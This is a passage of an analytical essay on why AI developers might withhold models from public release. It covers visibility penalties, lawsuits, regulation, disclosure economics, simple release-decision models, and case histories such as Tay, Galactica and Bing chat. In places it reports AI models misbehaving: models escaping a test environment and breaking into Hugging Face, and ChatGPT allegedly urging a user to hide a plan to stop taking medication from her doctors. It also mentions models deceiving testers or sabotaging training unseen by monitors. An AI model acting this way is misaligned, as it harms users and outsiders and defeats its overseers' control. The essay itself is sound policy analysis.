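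A single day's move in Anthropic's share price doesn't show how much a scandal cost the company. Anthropic sold the shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, with no failure to explain the drop. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* (2026) reports that they later fell below $83 for the first time, in premarket trading, on the day Axios reported employees' fears about unreleased models. But the market had other worries. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) noted that the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive shortly before the listing had unsettled investors. A sell-off in AI shares had also pulled down the wider market.

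### Courts

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They claimed wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a seller owe damages for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) also reports the allegation that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. The day the suit was filed, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. Pressure from a visible failure can therefore lead a company to fix problems as well as hide them.

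OpenAI argued in its defence that Raine's death, if it had any cause, came from "unauthorized, unintended, and improper use" of ChatGPT, and that its terms forbade seeking advice on self-harm. But in August it had admitted that the model's safety training might weaken in long conversations (News, *ChatGPT accused in the suicide of a young man*, 2025). Seven more lawsuits followed that November.

California's courts later combined the Raine case with others. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) relays the plaintiffs' summary of eight of the cases, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

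More lawsuits followed in October. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three, one over the suicide of a 15-year-old boy and two from people who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, also sued that month. They allege that GPT-4o designed a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her medication and urged her to hide the plan from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) reports that, like the Raines, they compare OpenAI's firm rule on copyright with its looser treatment of a danger to life. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and pointed out that it had since discontinued the model.

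These are all allegations. Judging by KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), the families still did not know around the end of November whether OpenAI would be held legally responsible.

Suits against Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, got further. The mother of a 14-year-old boy brought one of them, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, after his suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims, and in January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle that case and several others. A settlement pays the family, but other companies don't learn what a jury would have decided.

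Compensation for a death, however large, pays for harm. The visibility penalty in these cases is everything that follows from the coverage, such as parents forbidding their children to use ChatGPT. A company that complains about lawsuits in general is often complaining about compensation, which it ought to pay if its product caused the death.

### Regulators and legislators

On 30 September 2026 an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. OpenAI had been embarrassed that summer when its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in,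 so the disclosure could not have prompted it.

Senator Josh Hawley opened the Senate inquiry in September over a visible failure, the Hugging Face breach, according to another Axios report, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

An inquiry takes up executives' time and costs the company legal fees, even if it finds nothing. It can also uncover hidden failures, which raises *p* for all of them at once. There is no public estimate of the cost of either effect.

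Fines at least have upper limits. Allmendinger and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act allows fines for prohibited practices of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A fine tied to turnover grows with the company even if the harm doesn't, so much of it may look like a penalty for visibility rather than for harm. But a regulator may be fining the company for harms spread so thinly that nobody could sue over them.

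### Penalties for models that stay inside

A company that never releases a model has no customers who can post the model's rude answers or sue over its advice. Employees can still complain or leak, but they are far fewer and could lose their jobs for it. Keeping the model internal therefore removes most of the penalty for small, harmless failures.

A company can also face claims on behalf of people who never used its model. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. Both estates sued OpenAI. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit go ahead alongside hers, partly because the question of whether the chatbot caused her death is separate from whether it caused his, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026).

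OpenAI also faces suits over a mass shooting in Canada. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that the company told the court in November that it shouldn't share psychotherapists' duty to warn the authorities of a patient's credible threats. Both disputes involve a public product, but Adams and the shooting victims could be hurt without being its customers.

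A model can harm outsiders without being publicly released, as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. An organisation in that position could seek damages from the developer, much as it could from a human burglar's employer, but it would have to notice the intrusion, work out whose model was responsible and show that the developer was legally at fault. Keeping a model internal therefore lowers *p* for outsiders' claims, but not to zero, and if the model does something terrible, *H* may be just as large as after a public release. Regulators, senators and investors can also react once they hear of it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and it doesn't remove the company's legal risk either.

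### The costs beside the revenue

OpenAI told investors in the autumn of 2026 that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to a source's account relayed by The Paypers. That is about $137 million a day. If OpenAI lost or settled 20 of the lawsuits at $20 million each, it would pay $400 million, or about three days' revenue. Meta's $650 million settlement over face recognition in Illinois is one of the largest payments to date for an AI system's harm to privacy, and it would equal less than five days of OpenAI's revenue. The largest fine the EU's AI Act allows would equal about 26 days' revenue.

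These sums also shrink quickly relative to revenue as a company grows. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 1,300% more than a year earlier, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The same $400 million bill would have been about a third of its revenue in the first half of 2025 and about 2.5% a year later.

The costs could still be serious, because claims could multiply with the number of users. If courts held OpenAI responsible for one in a thousand of the roughly 560,000 ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, at $10 million each, it would owe $5.6 billion, or about six weeks' revenue. Comparing penalties with revenue also understates the burden, because developers spend most of what they earn. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second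 quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. A $1 billion penalty would have exceeded the second quarter's profit.

A fall in the share price could matter more than any of these other costs. By the end of November Anthropic was worth around $1.3 trillion, so a lasting fall of 1% would cost its shareholders $13 billion, about 75% of its third-quarter revenue. Shareholders would bear that loss first, and it would affect the company only when it raised money or paid staff in shares. The evidence for this cost is also the weakest, because no event study has yet shown how a frontier developer's shares respond to its own model's failures.

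A company that holds back a new model gives up only the revenue that model would have added, because it can keep selling its older ones. Even that amount can be large. When Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models in November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays", Scripps News reported.

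## When those costs lead a company to withhold a model

A company that expects a new model to embarrass it can repair the model, limit who uses it, or make its failures harder to notice, as well as simply release or withhold it. Some of these measures don't weaken the case for iterative deployment, but others undermine it even though the public still gets the model.

| Response | What the company does | Premise it damages |
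|---|---|---|
| Repair first | Fixes the fault, then releases the model | None |
| Delay | Releases the model later than it could | Lessons carry over to the next model |
| Restrict access | Admits only selected partners or vetted users | The developer notices failures |
| Keep it internal | Uses the model only for its own work | Companies keep releasing models |
| Patch quietly | Fixes a fault without telling anyone | Outsiders notice failures and adapt |
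| Make answers blander | Trains the model to avoid anything that might make a bad headline | Lessons carry over to the next model |
| Stop documenting | Avoids tests and records that could embarrass it later | The developer notices failures and repairs them |

Defenders of iterative deployment should welcome a company fixing a model's problems before release, because fear of a scandal then leads to more careful testing and people still get the model. A short delay does little harm, but a long one makes the jump in capability between public releases larger, as does keeping a model internal and later releasing its successor. The first public failures then come from a much stronger model, so they are less likely to be minor.

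A company that restricts access to a model still sees some failures, but a few partners have too few conversations with it to encounter many rare ones. If the company fixes a fault without announcing it, the model improves for its users, but a rival whose model has the same fault won't hear about it, and neither will anyone who has already acted on a wrong answer.

Blander answers are harder to judge. Refusing to explain how to make a poison makes a chatbot safer. Avoiding every medical question because one bad answer made the news prevents more embarrassing screenshots, but it also keeps people from learning what the chatbot would have said. Findings about this overly cautious version may not apply to the "helpful-only" versions that companies run internally, which answer everything.

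A company might also stop telling anyone about its failures, or even stop documenting them, which is worse because then the company can't learn from them either. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay by a participant in the MATS research programme, lists reasons for keeping safety findings private. Publishing a problem without a solution looks bad, and publishing a safety technique that works but costs too much invites people to ask why the company doesn't use it. The essay is openly speculative, and it suggests that duller reasons, such as lack of time, probably explain most unpublished work. It also cites Sandhaus and colleagues (2025), whose interviewees in the self-driving car industry said that safety knowledge gave their companies a competitive edge, which is a reason to withhold crash data from rivals.

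### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a company has to choose between releasing a new model publicly and using it only internally.

- Public release is worth *B* − *q*(*h* + *V*).
- Internal use is worth *b* − *r* × *s*(*k* + *V*).

*B* is everything the company gains if it releases the model, and *b* is what it gains if it doesn't. The chance of a serious failure is *q* in public use and *r* in internal use. The company would lose *h* from the harm caused by a public failure and *k* from the harm caused by an internal one. *V* is the visibility penalty, and *s* is the chance that outsiders find out about an internal failure. For simplicity, we assume they always find out about a public one.

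All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Let *B* be 100, *b* 60, *q* and *r* both 0.2, *h* 50, *k* 20 and *s* 0.25. Public release is then worth 90 − 0.2*V*, and internal use 59 − 0.05*V*. The company withholds the model only if *V* is greater than about 207, which is more than twice everything it hopes to gain from the release. In general, it withholds when

*V* > (*B* − *b* − *qh* + *rsk*) / (*q* − *rs*).

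The numerator is how much more releasing the model would be worth than withholding it if publicity did the company no harm (here 31). The denominator is how much release increases the probability that the company suffers a known failure (here 0.15).

Now suppose the model gets good enough to speed up the company's own research, which raises *b* to 85. Internal use is then worth 84 − 0.05*V*, and the threshold falls from 207 to 40. It falls because the company now gives up much less by avoiding embarrassment, even though the model is no more embarrassing than before.

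This result assumes that releasing a model interferes with using it for research. For instance, customers might take up scarce chips, engineers might spend months preparing the product, or rivals might use the model's answers to catch up. If a company could release the model and still use it just as well for research, *B* would rise by 25 along with *b*, and the threshold would go back to 207. Whether a company will withhold its best research model therefore depends heavily on how much release interferes with research.

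The decision also depends on *s*, the chance that outsiders learn of an internal failure. With *b* still at 85 and *V* at 50, release is worth 80 and internal use 81.5, so the company narrowly prefers to keep the model internal. If outsiders were certain to learn of any internal failure (*s* = 1), internal use would be worth only 71 and the company would release the model. The two options are equal when *s* is about 0.36, so even a moderate rise in *s* could change the decision.

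The company could also repair the model before releasing it. Suppose a repair cuts *q* from 0.2 to 0.05.

| Choice, with *b* = 85 and *V* = 50 | Internal failures become known a quarter of the time | Internal failures always become known |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 80 | 80 |
| Keep the model internal | 81.5 | 71 |
| Repair, then release | 95 minus the cost of repair | 95 minus the cost of repair |

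Repair is better than both alternatives if it costs less than 13.5 when internal failures become known a quarter of the time, or less than 15 when they always become known.

In the first case, the limit stays at 13.5 for any visibility penalty *V* above 40. The repaired model would fail in public 5% of the time, and the company would suffer a known internal failure equally often (0.2 × 0.25 = 5%), so a larger penalty makes both choices worse by the same amount. A repair that cut *q* only to 0.1 would leave the company with a reason to hide the model if *V* were large enough.

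The model also helps separate embarrassment from other motives. If *b* is 85, the company would release the AI model if *V* were zero, but a penalty of 50 leads it to withhold the model, so fear of embarrassment explains the decision. If *b* is 95, the company would withhold it anyway, because internal use is worth more than release even if nobody hears of a failure.

In this calculation, exposure does the same damage wherever the failure happens, which may be wrong. A leaked failure of a secret AI model can look like a cover-up. If the visibility penalty were twice as large for internal failures, the threshold would be 60 instead of 40.

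### Liability and the reward for not looking

So far the company has known the chance of failure. In practice it has to find out, and it can decide not to.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this choice in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took care, so it has good reason to investigate whenever the knowledge would prevent more harm than the investigation costs. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took too little care. If courts ask only whether it acted sensibly on what it knew, knowing less can be a defence, but not if they also treat the failure to investigate as negligent.

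Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden fault, which would cost the company 50 in compensation. Doing nothing costs 10 on average. A test costs 2. If it finds the fault, a repair costs 10 and works four times out of five. Testing then costs 6 on average, including repairs and the compensation owed when a repair fails, so a company under strict liability would choose to test.

The example changes once we add a visibility penalty for having known about the fault. If the repair fails and someone gets hurt, a reporter or a lawyer finds the test result, and the scandal costs the company another 150. Testing now costs 12 on average, so the company would rather not test. It is reasonable to punish a company that knew of a danger and ignored it, but the penalty discourages testing when a company that tested, tried to fix the fault and failed fares worse than one that never tested.

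Forcing companies to disclose what they know doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky pointed out that a disclosure rule gives consumers more of what companies already know, but can also discourage companies from gathering information. If disclosure is voluntary, a company can investigate knowing that it can withhold a bad result. Either rule can be better for society.

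Polinsky and Shavell found that the two rules are equivalent under strict liability, because a company that pays for all the harm anyway gains nothing by hiding the risk. The rules differ for a company that also faces a visibility penalty, because it would still avoid *V* by staying silent.

### Reading silence as bad news

In theory, hiding bad results shouldn't work. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that if sellers can prove how good their products are, buyers should assume the worst of any seller who stays silent.

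Suppose four AI companies have models with one, two, three and four serious faults. If none of them discloses its number, customers expect 2.5 faults in each model. The company with one fault gains by proving it has only one. The remaining three models then average three faults, so the company with two also gains by disclosing. That leaves an average of 3.5, so the company with three discloses as well. Customers can then work out that the last company's model has four.

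If this argument held for AI, a company couldn't escape embarrassment by keeping quiet, and outsiders would learn nearly everything. But it holds only if customers know that the company has the information. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a company with bad news can stay silent if outsiders think it might have no news. Outsiders can't distinguish an AI company that hasn't tested for a fault from one that tested and hid the result, so companies are more tempted not to keep records.

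Disclosure also has to be believable and do the company little harm. A company may keep a good result private because the details would help rivals, and outsiders can't check many claims about a model they can't use. Customers may also not draw the right conclusion from a company's silence. In laboratory experiments, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) found that people weren't suspicious enough of sellers who withheld information.

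Inferring problems from a company's silence works especially badly for internal models, because outsiders may not know the models exist. Even if they know a company is withholding a model, they can't easily tell whether the model misbehaves, costs too much to run, or is too useful to share. If they assume the worst, they will punish some companies that had good reasons to withhold a model, but ignoring the silence would reward companies that are hiding problems.

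Customers do have some power to demand more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60% of business leaders say they have deliberately slowed their use of AI for fear of errors. A developer that could prove its model reliable might win over some of these customers. This gives developers a commercial reason to fix faults and publish good results, but not to publish bad ones.

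### One company pays and the others learn

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that a company that discloses an AI incident suffers the consequences, such as bad publicity, while everyone who learns from it benefits, including many people outside the company. They defined incidents as cases where a system behaves in undesired or unexpected ways that cause or could cause harm. Because of this imbalance, companies tend to report their successes, which gives the public and regulators a skewed picture of the risks.

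*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) called this a "classic collective action problem". Suppose each of four developers has an incident to report. A company that reports loses 10 units through bad publicity, while each of the other three gains 6. If all four report, each gains 18 from the others' reports and loses 10 from its own, so each is 8 better off than if nobody had reported. But a company that stays silent while the others report keeps the full 18. Because each company does better by staying silent whatever the others do, none of them reports.

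Avin and colleagues added that the problem is worse if companies can't trust their competitors to share too. That suggests the damage to a company's reputation depends on how many others report. A company looks incompetent if it is the only one to admit a failure, but ordinary if three others report similar failures. If every rival reports incidents, a company that reports none may start to look suspicious. Reporting could then become normal, but some company has to report early, when the damage to its reputation is greatest.

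The same problem affects the decision to release a model. In the example above, the company gained 1.5 by keeping its model internal. If outsiders would have learned things worth 30 to them from public use, they lose twenty times what the company gains. The company has no reason to count that loss unless somebody pays it to or penalises it for staying silent.

Dario Amodei thinks companies can gain more from openness than this suggests. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract staff and competitors then copy them. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Attracting staff this way rewards a company for openness, and the reward might sometimes outweigh the bad publicity.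 But this is Amodei's account of his own company's recruiting, and the effect is easier to believe for a practice that sounds admirable than for an admission that the latest model deceived its testers.

### Patel's argument

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, worried that the leading companies would stop releasing anything close to their best models. He was writing about recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI models to build more capable ones, and those to build the next. He argued that as AI takes over AI research, the leading company will lose more and gain less by releasing its models.

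Before releasing a model publicly, a company has to build filters against misuse, design the product, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners, and handle legal work and publicity. It also has to train the model for tasks that customers want but that don't help AI research, such as designing slides. Patel thinks it is good for humanity that this work slows companies down, but a company racing to build the most powerful AI will resent the delay.

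He also expects releases to become unpopular. He wrote that AI may begin to fully automate some white-collar jobs within a year or two, though he conceded that the data don't show this yet. If each new model threatened another group of workers, companies might fear a backlash from the government or the public, much of which they could avoid by using their models only internally.

The benefits, meanwhile, would shrink. Patel argued that a company will earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by getting some extra use out of its current models. (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.)

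In the model's terms, Patel expects *b* to rise and *B* to fall. Neither change depends on embarrassment, so most of his argument would hold even if nobody ever criticised an AI company. The political reaction he describes is closer to embarrassment pressure, but a model that takes people's jobs may be working as its developer intended, so it isn't a visible failure and repairing it wouldn't help. If he is right about *b* and *B*, however, even a small fear of embarrassment could lead a company to withhold a model, as when the threshold fell from 207 to 40.

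Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* gives some reason to take him seriously, because it relays Axios's finding that people inside the two companies have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

Patel also worries that the same delay will matter more as progress speeds up. Trout and colleagues write that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a model six months ahead of the public one can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long. If the doubling time fell to two months, it could handle tasks eight times as long. Task length is only one measure of capability, though.

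He also expects the delays to get longer, but the early record doesn't support him. One participant in *If the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues*, an online discussion from early 2025, thought these periods had been stable or getting shorter. They estimated that GPT-4 was released about seven months after its main training ended, and that Anthropic's delay with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was between two and nine months. These are rough guesses from before models did much AI research, so they are weak evidence of what companies will do once their models are valuable researchers.

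When a company calls its model too dangerous to release, Patel replies that the company must solve all the problems blocking release, and others, before it can trust the model to build its successor. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they can't be relied on to catch it sabotaging the next model's training either.

If that is right, withholding a model doesn't save the cost of repair, because the company has to pay for it anyway. In the example, repairing and releasing the model is worth 95 minus the cost of repair. If the repair also cuts internal failures to 5%, repairing the model and keeping it internal is worth about 84 minus the same cost. Releasing it is then worth about 11 more, however expensive the repair is.

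Patel overstates the overlap, though. A public model has to resist thousands of strangers trying to trick it into helping with crimes, while a company can vet its own staff. The company can also use a model for research without making the repairs Patel thinks the model needs. His argument better supports the claim that companies shouldn't keep unsafe models internal than the prediction that they won't.

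### Rivals

The main reason to doubt Patel's forecast is that a company may lose customers if it withholds a model and a rival releases a similar one.

Anthropic held back an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, because it feared starting an arms race. NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT* reports that Amodei later called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI by making it. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had started the race.

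According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in a November 2026 essay that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He therefore called a six-week delay "very substantial". Such a delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. The same article reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was putting off training its next model.

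Free models add to the pressure. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two models with downloadable weights, could do many of the coding tasks that had taken Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion. A company that stopped releasing better models might soon be competing with products that anyone can run.

Suppose a rival's release would reduce the value of keeping the model internal by 30, because customers of the company's older models would leave. Then *b* falls from 85 to 55, and the threshold rises from 40 to 240. Competition can easily outweigh a strong fear of embarrassment, as long as rivals keep releasing. If every company withholds its best models for fear of the same regulators or headlines, none of them loses customers by doing so.

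### The need for revenue

Companies also need the revenue from releasing their models. Willison (2026) quoted an argument by Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, that developers earn back a large part of a model's training cost in the few months after they release it. After that, better models appear, competition grows and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay is expensive. Ball added that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved companies. He was objecting to government limits on access, but a company that restricts its own models would lose revenue for the same reasons.

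The forecasts that investors are reading support the same conclusion. Patel cites a leaked letter from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness. According to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*, the letter forecasts that Anthropic's annualised revenue will reach up to $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion under "heavy" restrictions. The lower figure would still be about five times the current rate. Aschenbrenner is not neutral, because Anthropic is one of his fund's largest bets and he is married to Amodei's chief of staff. But if he is even roughly right, a company that didn't sell its best models would give up a huge amount of revenue, and Patel's claim that the benefits of release are shrinking looks doubtful for the next year or so.

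A shortage of chips weakens this argument. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected partners in April 2026, it was already struggling to meet demand for its existing products, as Bloomberg noted in an article summarised in iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*. If a company can already sell all the computing it has, a large new model mostly replaces sales of older ones, so releasing it adds less revenue than it seems to. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether the talk of danger was "a cover story for a lack of compute", but gave no evidence for this.

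Ball wrote at the time that the best models might no longer become public in the usual way. His reasons were limited computing power, economics, competitive advantage and safety, and he didn't mention embarrassment. iPress also relays Bloomberg's report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were sharing information about how to stop Chinese developers from copying their models through distillation, or training a new model on an existing model's answers.

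Investors may also be more patient than Ball's argument implies. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Yet its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay to its next model made headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, but it suggests that a company with a convincing story about its future can hold back a model without an immediate financial crisis.

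A company with a long lead could escape most of the pressure from rivals and from its own bills. Competition only forces it to sell something better than its rivals' models, so if its second-best model is already better, releasing the best one adds little. If *B* falls from 100 to 90 in the example, with *b* at 85, the company withholds its best model even if *V* is zero. Patel's argument, which was about the leading company, is hardest to answer in this case. Such a lead has rarely lasted more than a few months, by Amodei's account, but a company that uses its best model for research might be able to extend it.

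## What companies did after public failures, 2016 to 2025

If embarrassment undermines iterative deployment, we would expect companies to respond to a publicized failure by releasing fewer models or releasing them later, letting fewer people use them, and saying less about the models' faults. The rival view is that an embarrassed company tests more and keeps releasing. A short pause fits both views, since repairs take time. Better evidence is how soon the public got a successor, who could use it, and what the company published about the cause of the failure.

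| Failure | What the company withdrew | Next public step | What it published about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay, March 2016 | The whole chatbot, within about a day | Zo, a tamer chatbot, in December 2016 | An apology two days after launch, blaming a coordinated attack |
| Meta's Galactica, November 2022 | The public demo, after three days | LLaMA for approved researchers in February 2023, then Llama 2 for general use in July | Nothing at the time |
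| Microsoft's Bing chat, February 2023 | Long conversations | Access without a waiting list from 4 May 2023 | Two suspected causes, after about a week |
| Google's Bard, February 2023 | Nothing | First public access on 21 March 2023 | A brief comment on the need for testing |
| Google's Gemini images, February 2024 | Pictures of people | Pictures of people again from late August 2024, for paying users first | Two causes, the day after the pause |
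| Google's AI Overviews (AI answers above search results), May 2024 | Answers to some kinds of question | More than 100 countries by October 2024 | A detailed account, about two weeks after launch |
| xAI's Grok, July 2025 | Offensive posts and, for a time, text replies on X | Grok 4, a day later | Faulty instructions, four days later |

### Microsoft in 2016 and in 2023

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to chat with young Americans. It was supposed to get smarter the more people talked to it, according to Fortune (2016). Within a day, users had gotten it to post racist abuse and praise of Hitler. Microsoft suspended the account after it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

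Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised on 25 March in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had filtered Tay's output, studied how various groups of people used it, and stress-tested it, but had overlooked a weakness that a group of users then exploited together. He didn't describe the weakness. He said Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident that it could better anticipate such attacks. Tay reappeared briefly by accident a few days later, but Microsoft never brought it back. Zo, a chatbot Microsoft released that December, avoided subjects such as politics and religion.

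Tay complicates the idea that lessons carry over from one release to the next. Microsoft already had a popular chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users, and built Tay partly to find out whether a similar chatbot would work in a very different culture. Years of harmless conversations between XiaoIce and its users had not prepared Microsoft for American Twitter.

Lee nevertheless defended public release, writing that to get AI right, "one needs to iterate with many people and often in public forums". He wrote this three years before GPT-2, and it was close to OpenAI's later doctrine. But Microsoft's next English-language chatbot was cautious, so the company could learn much less from it about the conversations that had gone wrong.

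In 2023 Microsoft behaved differently. On 7 February it launched a preview of a chatbot inside its search engine, Bing, and presented it as a reinvention of search (Microsoft, 2023). Users soon posted conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. It told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

About a week after launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* gave two reasons for the chatbot's failures. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. It also tended to copy the user's tone. Microsoft said it couldn't build such a product "solely in the lab". It also reported that 71% of the ratings on its AI answers were positive.

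On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. Since the trouble mostly began after 15 questions, this limit suppressed it almost completely, but it also stopped Microsoft from learning more about long conversations. A few days later Microsoft wrote that internal testing wouldn't typically find such long sessions, that finding them was the reason for testing in the open, and that it intended to bring them back. It first raised the limit to six exchanges per session, and by 25 March it allowed 20 per session and 200 per day, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). Microsoft was practicing iterative deployment on a small scale, lengthening conversations in steps instead of releasing stronger models.

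On 4 May 2023, Microsoft dropped the waiting list for the new Bing. The company reported that people had held more than half a billion chats with it by then (Microsoft, 2023).

So Microsoft, which had permanently withdrawn one chatbot in 2016, kept another running in 2023 and opened it to everyone within three months. But a chatbot that declares its love for a journalist is easier to laugh off than one that praises Hitler, and Bing's chatbot was part of a product that Microsoft badly wanted to succeed.

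### Galactica and its successor

Meta's Galactica was a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers and meant to summarise research, solve mathematical problems and help write articles. Meta put a demo online in mid-November 2022, and scientists quickly got it to produce confident nonsense. Vice reported that some of its citations named real authors but cited papers that didn't exist.

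Meta took the Galactica demo down on 17 November. In a statement quoted in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), the team thanked people for their feedback and said the models were still available to researchers. It gave no reason for the pause, and when Vice asked for comment, Meta pointed to the same statement. The Conversation noted that anyone could still use the code, so Meta had withdrawn only the easy way of trying the model.

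Fuller explanations came later. Joelle Pineau, who ran AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat a year afterwards that the company had wanted to make sure people "were not misled into using it" and had misjudged what they would expect. In a comment quoted by Willison (2023), Galactica's lead author, Ross Taylor, blamed the launch, writing that his overstretched team of eight had released a demo of an unrefined model "without checks".

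Taylor also said that the team had wanted to see what scientists would ask so that it could use their questions to train the model further. Galactica was therefore an attempt to learn from public use, and it ended after three days, which looks like what the objection predicts. But embarrassment may not fully explain the demo's removal even in this case. In Lambert's *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Taylor said that there was more to the story, which he wasn't sure he could tell, and that people would be astonished by the true reasons.

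OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, less than two weeks after Galactica's demo came down. ChatGPT also invented facts, as OpenAI admitted in its announcement, but the company kept it online. Pineau claimed that Galactica had made up less than other models because it had learned from scientific literature. Taylor doubted that a better model would have saved Galactica. He told Lambert that people still associated Meta with the 2016 US election, and that the language-model revolution was always going to start at a company with less "reputational baggage".

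If he is right, how much criticism a model draws for the same fault depends heavily on which company released it. The comparison is imperfect, because Galactica was meant for writing science, where an invented citation does more damage than in casual writing. Vice also reported that searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, and this filtering brought Meta a second round of criticism.

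Meta released its next language model, LLaMA, on 24 February 2023, and this time researchers had to apply for access. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) explained that the company would approve them case by case "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". But when someone asked about the application form, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, reportedly replied to them, according to VentureBeat, that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face".

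LeCun's answer is the most direct evidence in any of these cases that a public failure narrowed access to the next model. It also shows how little we can learn from an official explanation, since anyone who read only Meta's announcement would have thought the company restricted access for fear of misuse. But somebody leaked LLaMA's weights about a week later, and in July Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use.

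### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google delayed its chatbot even though the company had not yet had a comparable failure. It announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in 2021, but in late 2022 the public could still try it only in a tightly limited app. At a staff meeting that December, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, who led its AI work, replied that mistakes would hurt Google more because people have to trust its answers, according to Newsio (2022), republishing CNBC's report. Dean cited "reputational risk" and said that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup", Entrepreneur reported.

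Google's leaders have since given slightly different accounts of why the company didn't release its chatbot sooner. In the autumn of 2025 Pichai said that Google would probably have launched it "a few months down the line". He said it still had many problems and hadn't reached the point where people "would've been okay with Google putting out that product" (Fortune, 2025). City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reports that he again mentioned reputational risk. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said that Google had underinvested in the technology and was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things", according to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*.

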